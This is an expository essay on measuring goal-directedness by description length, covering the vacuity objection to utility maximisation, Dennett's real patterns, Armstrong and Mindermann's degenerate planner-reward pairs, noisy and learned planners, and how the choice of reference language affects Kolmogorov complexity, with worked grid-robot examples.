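# Goal-directedness as compression: when a utility function and a planner describe behaviour more briefly than the behaviour itself

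## What the description-length test is and what it answers

The description-length test is a proposed way of telling goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour. It compares two descriptions of the same behaviour. The direct description maps situations to actions without mentioning a goal. The goal-based description consists of a goal and a general procedure for pursuing goals, from which a reader could work out the actions. If the goal-based description is much shorter, the behaviour counts as goal-directed. If it is no shorter, including a goal has not made the description more compact. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind and information theory, and its present form is mostly a reply to the complaint that some utility function fits any behaviour.

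A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation or history, the action a system takes or the probability of each action. Thermostats and chess players both have policies. A utility function assigns a number to outcomes or histories, with higher numbers for better ones, and a reward function assigns a number at each step. A planner is a procedure that takes a utility function and a model of the environment and returns a policy. Route-finding software, for example, takes a destination and a map and returns the turns. Description length is the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to specify something in a fixed language. Specifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log2(N) bits, so one move out of four takes 2 bits and one square out of a hundred takes about 6.6.

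### The vacuity objection and the reply

People often describe a capable agent as maximising a utility function, and theorems support this by showing that an agent whose preferences under uncertainty meet a few consistency conditions acts as though it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this does not make the agent goal-directed. Ronny Fernandez (2019) restates Shah's argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* before answering it. For any system, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to anything else it might have done, and the system maximises that function perfectly. Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. It does not want to twitch for as long as possible and does nothing to protect its ability to twitch, yet it perfectly maximises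 the function that assigns 1 to its actual twitches. The vacuity objection is therefore that saying something maximises a utility function rules out no behaviour.

Fernandez accepts all of that but denies that it settles the matter. He imagines having to send someone a Python program that predicts the robot. He could send one that prints "twitch" over and over, or one that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks whichever scores best on the utility function that singles out the actual ones. The second program is longer and predicts no better. Fernandez asserts this more than he proves it, but it holds for Shah's function because writing that function down requires writing down what the robot does, so the function already contains the policy. The phrase "whatever the robot actually does" looks short only because it refers to the robot without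 describing its behaviour, and a reader who has never seen the robot cannot work out any of its twitches from the phrase. Fernandez compares it to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

The reply therefore leaves the objection standing and changes the question. Every policy maximises some utility function; only some policies maximise a short one.

### A robot on a grid

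Numbers make this easier to see. Picture a robot on an open grid of 10 by 10 squares. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, and it heads by a shortest route for one particular square, where it stops. The direct description is a table with an entry for each of the other 99 squares. An entry picks one of four moves and costs 2 bits, which makes 198 bits in all. (Strictly, the table should also mark the square where the robot stops, for another 6.6 bits. The sum lets it off.)

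The goal-based description starts with the goal square, which takes log2(100) = 6.6 bits to specify. A planner that finds shortest routes then determines the move from each of the 18 squares that share a row or column with the goal, because only one move brings the robot closer. From each of the other 81 squares, the robot can get closer by moving along either the row or the column. If it chooses between them in no particular pattern, the description has to record each choice, at 1 bit a square. The total is 6.6 + 81 = 87.6 bits plus the length of the planner program, which depends on the language.

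Shah's utility function does much worse on the same grid. It assigns 1 to the move the robot makes from each square and 0 to the other three moves. Specifying it means picking one of four moves for each of 99 squares, which takes 198 bits. The table of moves takes the same number of bits, so adding the planner makes this description longer than the table.

| Bits needed | 10 by 10 grid | 100 by 100 grid |
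|---|---|---|
| Direct description (table of moves) | 198 | 19,998 |
| Goal square | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Tie-breaking | 81 | 9,801 |
| Goal-based description, without the planner | 87.6 | 9,814.3 |
| Saving, before paying for the planner | 110.4 | 10,183.7 |

The planner is the same program in both columns. A saving of 110 bits probably wouldn't offset its length, but a saving of ten thousand probably would. Since the saving grows roughly with the number of squares, it exceeds the length of any fixed planner once the grid is large enough. The same holds for mazes, because a table of turns grows with every new junction while the instruction "reach the exit" stays the same length.

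Of the 87.6 bits, 81 record how the robot breaks ties, which has little to do with its goal. If the robot always moves along the column first when it has the choice, one extra line in the planner replaces those 81 bits. If it tosses a coin at each tie, the tosses don't need to be recorded either, provided the description covers the robot's policy (an equal chance of each move) rather than one particular run of moves.

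Departures from the goal also add bits to the description. If the robot turns the wrong way at some square for reasons unrelated to the goal, the description has to name the square and the actual move, which takes roughly seven or eight bits. On the small grid, about fifteen such exceptions use up the whole saving. So the test measures the degree to which a goal describes a policy.

### Why most policies fail

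Very few policies can be described in 110 fewer bits than their tables take. The small grid has 4^99, or 2^198, possible tables. A description that saves at least k bits is a string of at most 198 − k bits, and only about 2^(198 − k) such strings exist. Each string describes at most one policy, so at most about one policy in 2^k has a description that short. That is about one in a thousand for a saving of 10 bits and about one in 10^33 for a saving of 110 bits.

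The argument assumes only that someone fixes the language before looking at the policy. It applies to short descriptions of every kind, and those made of a goal and a planner are just one kind, so the share of policies that pass the test can only be smaller than the share with any short description. This makes "goal-directed" informative again, because it excludes almost every possible policy, whereas "maximises some utility function" excluded none.

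A short description does not by itself establish a goal, since a policy that always takes the same action has about the shortest description possible. The count also includes all possible tables, but the things people build, breed or find are not a random sample of them, and most have some short description. In practice, the comparison that matters is often between a short direct description and a short goal-based one, and the counting argument does not help with that.

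### Dennett's stances and real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied both halves of the idea, twenty years apart. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considered how a player might predict the moves of a chess computer. From the physical stance, the player would use the laws of nature to trace the machine's physical state forward, which Dennett calls pointless and herculean, though possible in principle. From the design stance, the player would follow the program step by step and trust that the machine works as designed. The best machines of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, in which the player ascribes certain information and goals to the machine, works out the most reasonable move given both, and expects that move.

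Dennett's 1971 account is already a goal-based description if we read "goals" as a utility function, "information" as a model of the environment, and "work out the most reasonable move" as a planner. However, it does not include a measure. Dennett treats the choice of stance as pragmatic, and says that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategy someone uses to predict it.

That left Dennett open to an early objection related to the vacuity objection: one can also predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to. As the book section *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* recounts, he answered by attributing beliefs and desires only to systems whose behaviour nobody could predict reliably and in bulk without the intentional stance. This excludes the lectern, because the physical stance predicts its behaviour just as well. But it also seems to exclude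 people if a Martian super-scientist could predict them by physics alone. A test based on description length weakens this worry, because the Martian's advantage is computing power, which does not shorten a description.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) added a criterion of description length. His example is a printed frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, forming five black bars down the frame. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. This "bit map" can transmit anything, including pure noise, and corresponds to the table in the robot example. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if nothing much shorter than the series itself can reproduce it. He then counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone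 can concoct it".

Dennett printed six such frames with different amounts of random noise. When the noise is light, the bar pattern and a list of exceptions together take far fewer than 900 bits. Heavier noise lengthens the list until it cancels the saving, and in the worst frame the description is slightly longer than the bit map. The amount of noise needed to cancel the saving depends on the code. Naming one dot in 900 takes 9.8 bits, so if a quarter of the dots are wrong, a list of all 225 would take more than 2,200 bits. A code based only on the error rate needs about 730, which is still below 900, so the pattern can be detected at that level of noise, but only with a good code.

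A footnote in the same paper considers sending a name for each frame instead of its bit map. The system of names has to cover every possible frame, and Dennett points out that in the worst case a name is then as long as the bit map. Similarly, calling the twitching robot's utility function "U7" doesn't shorten the description unless the receiver already has the list that includes U7.

Dennett then applied the point to minds using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a single fixed rule. In principle, one can build a universal computer of about 10^13 cells in this grid and have it play chess. Anyone who recognises the chess player can guess its next move by asking what a good move would be, instead of updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. Much of the saving is in computation, though Dennett calls it a stupendous compression, because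 the rule of Life is already tiny and predicts perfectly, but slowly.

Fernandez distinguishes two savings from modelling a system as a utility maximiser: it may spare the observer time and computation, or it may give a shorter program for the same predictions. Shah's reply concerns the first. He points out that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by treating them as though they pursued goals, yet nobody concludes that laptops will take over the world. This seems right as an objection to a definition based on the observer's convenience. It has less force against a definition based on the shortest program, because the length of that program does not depend on how little the owner knows about laptops. A more basic answer, also from the discussion under the post, is that mice are goal-directed too, and a definition that implied they were dangerous would be a bad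 one. How well a system pursues its goal is a separate question from whether it has one.

Philosophers have since developed the link between patterns and compression in its own right. Manolo Martínez and a co-author, for instance, derive a criterion for real patterns from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object.

### The stone, the thermostat and the Go player

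In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the contrast between stances into a calculation. They call a system a device when they describe it directly, as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by the function it optimises. Three examples adapted from Dennett show what results the comparison should give.

Newton's laws directly give the parabola that a falling stone follows. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path rather than another, and the goal would need so many added clauses to explain it that it wouldn't shorten the description.

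The thermostat is a borderline case because its two descriptions are about equally long. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes it as a device, and "keep the temperature close to the setting" describes it as an agent. Dennett's paper on patterns had already allowed for such cases. Two observers may find different patterns in the same data and both get rich by betting on them, and no further fact would make one of them wrong.

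The figure of 198 bits overstates how much the robot on the open grid differs from the thermostat, at least when the robot breaks ties by a fixed rule. The rule "Move along the column until you are level with row 4, then along the row to column 7" describes its behaviour completely and briefly without a planner, so the table was a weak comparison. Adding walls to the grid favours the goal-based description, because the simple rule then runs the robot into dead ends and needs a patch for each of them, whereas the goal and the planner stay the same and only the map changes. A fair test therefore compares the goal-based description with the best direct description available, in a world with some structure.

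The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is at the opposite extreme from the stone. It takes a board position and proposes a move in one pass, without searching through future positions. Described as a device, it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but Orseau and colleagues write that it is very simple to describe as an agent that wants to win at Go. Because the network does no search, the example also shows that the test concerns behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it. A player that searches ahead and a lookup table that reproduces its every move have the same policy, and so the same description lengths. Some philosophers would object to this. According to Dennett, Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if a matching pattern of structures exists inside the head. Dennett replies that a system can conform to a good rule without representing it anywhere,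 as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics.

The Go example is slightly oversimplified, however. "It wants to win" plus a perfect planner predicts perfect play, and the network did not play perfectly. A description of the network's actual moves must be longer, because it has to account for every difference from perfect play.

### What anyone running the test has to choose

The planner comes first, because a utility function implies no behaviour without one. A perfect planner will misdescribe every system that makes mistakes, including the Go network, so the planner needs some allowance for error. It must also be generic. A planner written specifically for the twitching robot could contain the entire twitching pattern, and then even an empty utility function would seem to explain all the robot's behaviour. The behaviour can also be written into the agent's beliefs. Suppose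 the grid robot wanted only to avoid trapdoors, and believed that from each square every direction but one led to a trapdoor. Its utility function would be short, but its beliefs would contain its entire table of moves. Dennett noted in 1971 that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other, so Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, has to apply to the agent's prior beliefs as well as to its utility function.

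The test also requires a choice of language in which to measure the lengths. The description of the grid robot as an agent is short if the language has a built-in word for "shortest route", but otherwise it must include the whole route-finding program. Fernandez is reassured that lengths measured in any two programming languages differ by at most an additive constant. But the constant can be large, and the comparison on the small grid involves only 110 bits.

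The last question is how to compute the test, since nobody can search all possible descriptions for the shortest. Published methods differ in what they start from. One starts from a record of what a system did and compares how well modelling the system as an agent or as a device accounts for that record. Another starts from the full policy and measures how much a candidate utility function helps to predict it. A third also starts from the policy, but compares its complexity with that of every other policy that does at least as well by the same utility function.

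## Choosing the planner

The planner has to be generic, since one written for a single system can contain the whole policy and leave the utility function empty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that a preference for short descriptions is not enough to exclude such planners. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, and had in mind a machine that observes people to find out what they want. People make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer both what a person wants and how that person gets from wants to actions.

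### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe the world as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function R gives every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. Given R, a planner p returns the policy p(R). The planner contains all of the person's rationality, errors and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows the full policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, so watching for longer would reveal nothing new.

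Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy π. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The vacuity objection fits a utility function to any behaviour with the planner held fixed, whereas this theorem fits a planner with the reward function held fixed. This is a serious problem for a machine designed to help, because whatever it does, some reward function remains possible under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

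The usual cure for this kind of ambiguity is to prefer simpler hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, and construct three pairs that fit any policy π:

- The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function, and the reward function is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to the action π prescribes in each state and 0 to all others.
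- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to the prescribed action and 0 to all others.

They call these pairs degenerate. The reward function in the greedy pair is the one Shah wrote for the twitching robot.

### Why the degenerate pairs are short

On the grid, Shah's function took 198 bits because the description listed it entry by entry. A program can instead compute the function from the shortest pair that reproduces the robot's policy, such as a route-finder and a goal square. The program runs the route-finder to get the move from each square, then assigns a reward of 1 to that move and 0 to any other. The greedy planner that goes with this reward needs only a loop that compares values in most programming languages. The resulting pair is a few lines of code longer than the original, and the other two degenerate pairs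 take similar steps to build.

If these steps never add more than c bits, every degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair compatible with the policy. The size of c depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that gives one favoured pair a one-symbol name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the claim to languages in which the steps add few bits.

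Opposite goals can also give descriptions of almost equal length. If we negate the reward function and also negate the planner, so that it treats rewards as penalties, the policy stays the same. A robot that wants to reach row 4, column 7 and plans well makes the same moves as a robot that wants to avoid that square and plans as badly as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann give a more natural example from poker. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out the odds from the cards. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he holds the unlikely hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Her decision to call doesn't show which one she has. Knowing the procedure in her head would,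 and in practice her play in other hands might too.

A tie between opposite goals matters little for the description-length test, since both descriptions make the robot equally goal-directed. The indifferent planner is a bigger problem, because it turns any direct description into a goal-based one with only a few extra lines. Conversely, any goal-based description is itself a program that outputs the policy, so if direct descriptions can be any kind of program, the shortest one is never much longer than the shortest goal-based one. With a free choice of planner, the two lengths therefore differ by at most a fixed constant, whatever the policy, and the test can't distinguish the twitching robot from the Go network.

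Several obvious repairs fail. Penalising running time as well as length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function fails because zero is the simplest reward function, and limiting only the complexity of the planner fails because the greedy planner is about as simple as planners get. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. However, one can use the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest, which splits the complexity in any proportion, including equally.

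### Is the sensible pair longer?

The degenerate pairs are therefore near the minimum length, but the argument doesn't establish the length of the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgement about what the person wants and where the person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is well above the minimum, but they don't prove it and describe their arguments as mostly qualitative.

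The first argument concerns the detail that a sensible pair must contain. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about rationality also vary. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier judgements, about which choices in a standard puzzle about gambles are rational. A decomposition therefore seems to contain information about whoever made it, in addition to the information in the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

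Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, accepted that the degenerate pairs are short but denied that these arguments show the sensible pair to be longer. If the sensible pair happens to be the shortest way of generating the policy, he argued, then the degenerate pairs are slightly longer, because each has to contain the sensible pair to produce the policy. The construction of the degenerate pairs doesn't rule this out. Neither does showing that the sensible pair is very complex, since human behaviour is very complex and the shortest program for it must be too. Kokotajlo suspected that the sensible pair was not in fact the shortest way, but he objected that the paper had not shown this.

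He also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws. One could instead leave the initial conditions empty and have a law that specifies the whole history, or put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. The descriptions these splits give are also at most a few lines longer than the shortest, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

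Armstrong replied that physicists mainly want to predict events, which corresponds to working out the policy, and that dividing a policy into wants and mistakes is a further step. He also tried to close the gap that Kokotajlo had found. The sensible pair determines the person's bias in every state, meaning how far the actual choice falls short of the best one. For the degenerate pairs, the bias is the same in every state. Armstrong argued that the sensible pair must therefore hold enough information to generate both the policy and a complicated map of biases, much as a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures is normally larger than a file that unpacks into one. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what it is meant to prove. If the sensible pair is the shortest program for the policy, generating the biases as well requires no extra information. Armstrong conceded that this was possible,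 but thought the lack of any known simple way to compute the biases from the policy was evidence against it.

If Kokotajlo's supposition is true, a simple way does exist: run every program of the right length until one prints the policy, then read the planner and the reward function off that program. No computer could finish this search, so centuries of failure are little evidence of whether it would work. The variation between judges is probably a harder problem for him, because if different cultures split the same behaviour into planner and reward differently, the shortest program can agree with at most one of them. Another participant doubted that there was anything to find, and said it would be astonishing if human behaviour came from a reward function in the head.

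Both sides accept that the shortest pairs of planner and utility function are within a constant of the policy's own length. The description-length test is therefore useless if the planner can be chosen freely, whichever side is right.

### One planner for many systems

The remedy is to choose the planner before looking at the behaviour. Shah's reward function still fits every policy, but it then has to encode the whole policy, and those bits count towards the description's length.

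Once the planner is fixed, we have to decide whether to count its length as part of the description. If we count it, and direct descriptions may be programs of any kind, a planner and a goal can't describe a single system more briefly than the shortest direct description, because a direct description could include a copy of both. Leaving out the planner's length therefore saves at most roughly that length on one system. The savings in the grid example could be larger because a table of moves cannot contain a route-finder. The case for the planner is stronger when it serves many systems, since each separate direct description then needs its own copy of whatever the systems have in common.

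Suppose the route-finder takes 1,000 bits and is shared by a collection of robots on the 10 by 10 grid, each with its own goal square. As before, each robot's table of moves takes 198 bits, while its goal square and record of tie-breaks together take 87.6.

| Robots sharing the planner | Tables of moves | Planner, goals and tie-breaks | Goal-based cost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 1,087.6 | 1,087.6 |
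| 10 | 1,980 | 1,876 | 187.6 |
| 100 | 19,800 | 9,760 | 97.6 |

With ten robots, using the planner saves as many bits as it takes to describe the planner, and with a hundred, the planner adds only 10 bits to the description of each robot. For a large enough collection, ignoring the planner's length is a fair approximation.

Sharing one planner across the robots also rules out most of the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner returns the same policy for every robot, so it fails as soon as two robots behave differently. The greedy planner can reproduce all their behaviour, but each reward function must then contain a complete policy, so the description is never shorter than the behaviour, however many robots there are. The negated planner still passes the test, because one negation covers the whole collection. Whoever runs the test has to exclude it by stipulating that planners maximise.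 Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices normative assumptions and conclude that observation cannot supply them.

Fixing the planner makes an agent with unusual biases look less goal-directed than it is. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulate an agent that knows it will give in to temptation. It takes a longer, more dangerous path to a large reward to avoid passing a smaller one where it would stop. The agent pursues the large reward with some determination, but under a planner without this weakness, each step of the detour would count as a mistake.

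The bias can be added to the planner, which is worthwhile when it shortens the total description. This takes some extra code, plus a few bits per agent to set the strength of temptation. If many agents in the collection have the bias, they share the code, so it adds little to each agent's description and removes a long list of exceptions. The full length of the code counts against an agent whose bias no other agent shares. The score therefore measures how well a system pursues a goal in the way that other systems do, and a very alien agent could score poorly for that reason.

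### Planners that make mistakes

A perfect planner always picks the best action, so the test fails if the system does anything else even once. Suppose the system makes 100 choices, each between four actions, and picks the best one 90 times. The code length, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the planner gave to the system's actions. The perfect planner gave zero probability to the actions the system took in the other ten choices, so its code length is infinite.

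If the planner makes a mistake 10% of the time, with the three wrong actions equally likely, each best action has a probability of 0.9 and takes 0.15 bits to encode. Each mistake has a probability of 1/30 and takes 4.9 bits. The 90 best actions and 10 mistakes take about 62.7 bits in total, or 0.63 a step. Encoding the actions as random guesses would take 2 bits a step, or 200 in all, so using the goal saves about 137 bits, before counting the bits needed to describe the utility function.

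The assumed error rate doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is not zero:

| Error rate the planner assumes | Code length in bits | Saving against chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | none |
| 0.1% | 115.6 | 84.4 |
| 1% | 83.6 | 116.4 |
| 10% | 62.7 | 137.3 |
| 25% | 73.2 | 126.8 |
| 50% | 115.8 | 84.2 |
| 75% | 200 | 0 |

At an error rate of 75%, the planner picks all four actions equally often, so it predicts no better than chance. One could choose the best error rate after seeing the data and use a few bits to state it, or average over many rates, as Orseau and his co-authors do.

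With a constant error rate, a disastrous mistake is as likely as a trivial one. The standard alternative is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, so worse mistakes are rarer. A single number, β, sets how strongly value matters. If the best of four actions beats the other three by enough to be chosen 90% of the time, halving that advantage reduces the probability to 63%. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary from state to state, to allow for people who are reliable in some situations and careless in others. This fits more kinds of behaviour, but a function over states can also encode information about the policy, so the test has to include the function's length in the total description length.

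None of these planners allows for patterns in the mistakes. Suppose a robot departs from the best action at 30 of the 100 choices, always because of the same habit. The best constant error rate is 30%, which gives a code length of 136 bits and saves only 64. A planner that included the habit could predict nearly every move and save close to 200 bits, minus the bits needed to describe the habit. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) presents a method that gets some of this benefit without specifying the habit in advance. The method assigns probabilities to whole policies instead of separate actions, so a departure from the best action counts as evidence about the person's policy, and the predictions adapt within a single episode. In the paper's tests, its predictions of human behaviour were as accurate as those of models trained to imitate people, and it needed far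 less data.

Agents that are still learning raise a related difficulty. If the ten mistakes in the 100 choices all fell within the first twenty, a planner with an error rate of 50% for those twenty and 1% afterwards would describe the choices in 37 bits instead of 63, plus about 7 bits to specify when the error rate changed. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier research on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumed that those people's policies stayed fixed.

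*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) avoids assuming a specific model of the demonstrator's mistakes. It proposes specifying an upper limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy, then keeping every reward function consistent with that limit. But the limit doesn't assign probabilities to actions, so it yields no code length without a further assumption.

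Choosing the wrong planner probably harms the description-length test less than it harms reward inference. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, though under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error grows only in proportion to the error in the human model. Code length grows only with the number and size of the planner's wrong predictions, as long as the planner never assigns zero probability to a move the system makes. The test might therefore measure roughly how goal-directed a system is even if it identifies the wrong goal.

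### Planners learned from examples

When a system's biases are unknown, one could try to learn its planner from its behaviour. Shah and colleagues tested this on six kinds of simulated demonstrator in random 14-by-14 mazes, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly. The others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, planned around temptation, underestimated the chance of slipping, or overestimated it. Each kind also had a version that chose its actions with Boltzmann noise, which made twelve demonstrators in all.

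The learned planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure lets it approximate a standard planning algorithm. It took a maze and a reward function and returned a policy. In one method, the researchers trained it on 7,000 policies whose reward functions they knew, then held it fixed and searched for the reward functions that best explained another 1,000 policies. They scored each inferred reward function by planning perfectly for it and measuring the share of the maximum true reward that the resulting behaviour earned.

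| Planner used to infer the rewards | All twelve demonstrators | Perfect demonstrator | Same, with Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate a perfect planner | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network trained to imitate a noisy planner | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network trained on demonstrators with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network trained from scratch along with the rewards | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
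| Exact planning algorithm | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, at least when every planner was a network, but Shah and colleagues thought the loss from using an approximate planner outweighed this gain. For a perfect demonstrator, the exact algorithm scored 98.1% and the learned network 86.9%. The exact algorithm also did better on all five biased demonstrators without noise, even though it did not model their biases. With noisy demonstrators, the learned planner mostly did better, and its average was higher than the exact algorithm's. In these mazes, the exact algorithm handled systematic biases surprisingly well, perhaps because a biased demonstrator often still ends up at the best square. It failed badly when it made no allowance for random error.

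The network trained from scratch is the most instructive case for the description-length test. Its inferred rewards were worthless, scoring 2.6% for every demonstrator. But when the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the perfect demonstrator's moves, compared with 62% for the network trained on known rewards and 26% for the exact algorithm. (Ties between equally good moves make high accuracy difficult.) Anyone comparing only code lengths would therefore have chosen the network trained from scratch. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect this result, in which a planner predicts well while its reward function carries almost no information.

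Shah and colleagues first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then trained it together with the rewards, which raised the average score to about 86%. This works because it builds in the assumption that demonstrators plan fairly well. They also assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar mazes, but they note that this assumption alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish someone who maximises a reward from someone who minimises its negative.

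Later research has kept more of the planner's structure. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), Doering, Malladi and colleagues trained one model on many simulated pedestrians. The model has separate parts for what a pedestrian wants and which places the pedestrian believes are open. Training required labels for the pedestrians' true wants and beliefs, and such labels exist only in simulation. The model also assumes that people walk close to the shortest route, because goals can't be inferred from strongly irrational routes. The researchers treat a hand-written planner as the approximate upper limit on performance, since it closely matches how the simulated pedestrians choose routes.

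Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, keep a generic planner and learn only three numbers for each simulated driver. This is an attractive compromise for a description-length test, because three numbers take few bits to state and are far too few to hold a policy. The drivers plan well, but only for the objects they notice, and the numbers describe each driver's tendency to notice or ignore parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses one patch and avoids the next, where slipping would be more dangerous. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies and tried to recover each driver's numbers from 125 journeys. A tendency to ignore cones showed up clearly in the driving, but a tendency to ignore parked cars was harder to detect, because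 the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers usually noticed them anyway.

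## Choosing the language in which lengths are measured

A route-finder might take 1,000 bits in one programming language and 20 in another that has a built-in command for shortest routes. The description-length test therefore needs a fixed language, and which language is chosen can reverse its result.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

To define length exactly, we fix a reference machine, which is a computer or programming language that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine output the object. A string that repeats "ab" 16 times has a short program, while a string of 32 letters and digits picked at random almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The program for a policy takes a situation as input and returns the move, or the probability of each move.

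Changing the language changes K, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. Suppose an interpreter for the second language, written in the first, takes c bits. Putting it in front of any program in the second language gives a program in the first, so K in the first language is at most K in the second plus c. An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse bound, with its own constant. This result is called the invariance theorem.

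The theorem sets no limit on the constant, and the two interpreters can differ enormously in length. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme case. On an ordinary machine, a string s recording the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits. A second machine outputs s when its input is the single bit 0, and when its input starts with 1, it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine is also universal, and it makes every ordinary program only one bit longer. But s has a complexity of one bit on the second machine, and an interpreter for that machine on the ordinary one has to contain all of s.

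Replacing s with the twitching robot's list of twitches gives the robot a one-bit direct description, and replacing it with Shah's utility function gives the robot a one-bit goal. There are few short programs, so any one machine can give only a few policies descriptions or goals this short. The trick therefore works only for someone who has seen the policy before choosing the machine.

### A planner that costs 1,000 bits

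Description lengths also differ between ordinary languages by enough to change which description is shorter for small systems. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the goal-based description of the grid robot takes 1,088 bits on the 10 by 10 grid, while the table of moves takes only 198. On the 100 by 100 grid, the goal-based description is shorter, at about 10,800 bits compared with 19,998 for the table.

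On a grid with n squares to a side, the table takes 2(n² − 1) bits, the goal square takes 2 log2(n), and the ties take (n − 1)². Excluding the planner, the goal-based description therefore saves n² + 2n − 3 − 2 log2(n) bits, and it is shorter overall once this saving exceeds the planner's length.

| Planner's length in the chosen language | Smallest grid on which the goal-based description wins |
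|---|---|
| 20 bits | 5 by 5 |
| 300 bits | 17 by 17 |
| 1,000 bits | 31 by 31 |
| 10,000 bits | 100 by 100 |

If a planner takes 20 bits in one language and 10,000 bits in another, people using the two languages will disagree about every grid from 5 by 5 to 99 by 99 and agree about all the others. The invariance theorem likewise guarantees agreement only about large enough systems. This excludes a thermostat, because both of its descriptions are far shorter than any likely interpreter.

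These sums leave out the map. An open grid hardly needs one, but a 100 by 100 grid with walls has 19,800 places between neighbouring squares where a wall could stand, so a map with one bit for each takes 19,800 bits. If the goal-based description has to include the map, the planner and the goal bring its total to more than 20,800 bits, and the table, which needs no map, is then shorter. It is probably fairest to let both descriptions use the map without counting its bits, since the environment is there whether or not the robot has a goal.

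### Why the gap vanishes

A direct description that can be any program can include its own copy of the planner and the goal. To turn this into an inequality, take the shortest program for a utility function U, which has K(U) bits, and the shortest program for an environment E, which has K(E) bits. Add a planner and a few lines that pass U and E to it, for c bits in all. Joined together, these pieces form a single program that outputs π, the best policy for U in E. Since K(π) is the length of the shortest program that outputs π,

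K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + c.

(The sum assumes, as is usual, that each program marks its own end, so the machine can tell where the next begins.) On the 100 by 100 grid, the shortest direct description is therefore at most about 10,800 bits, and the goal-based description's saving of roughly 9,200 bits is only a saving over tables. If both descriptions can use the map without encoding it, K(E) drops out and the same bound holds.

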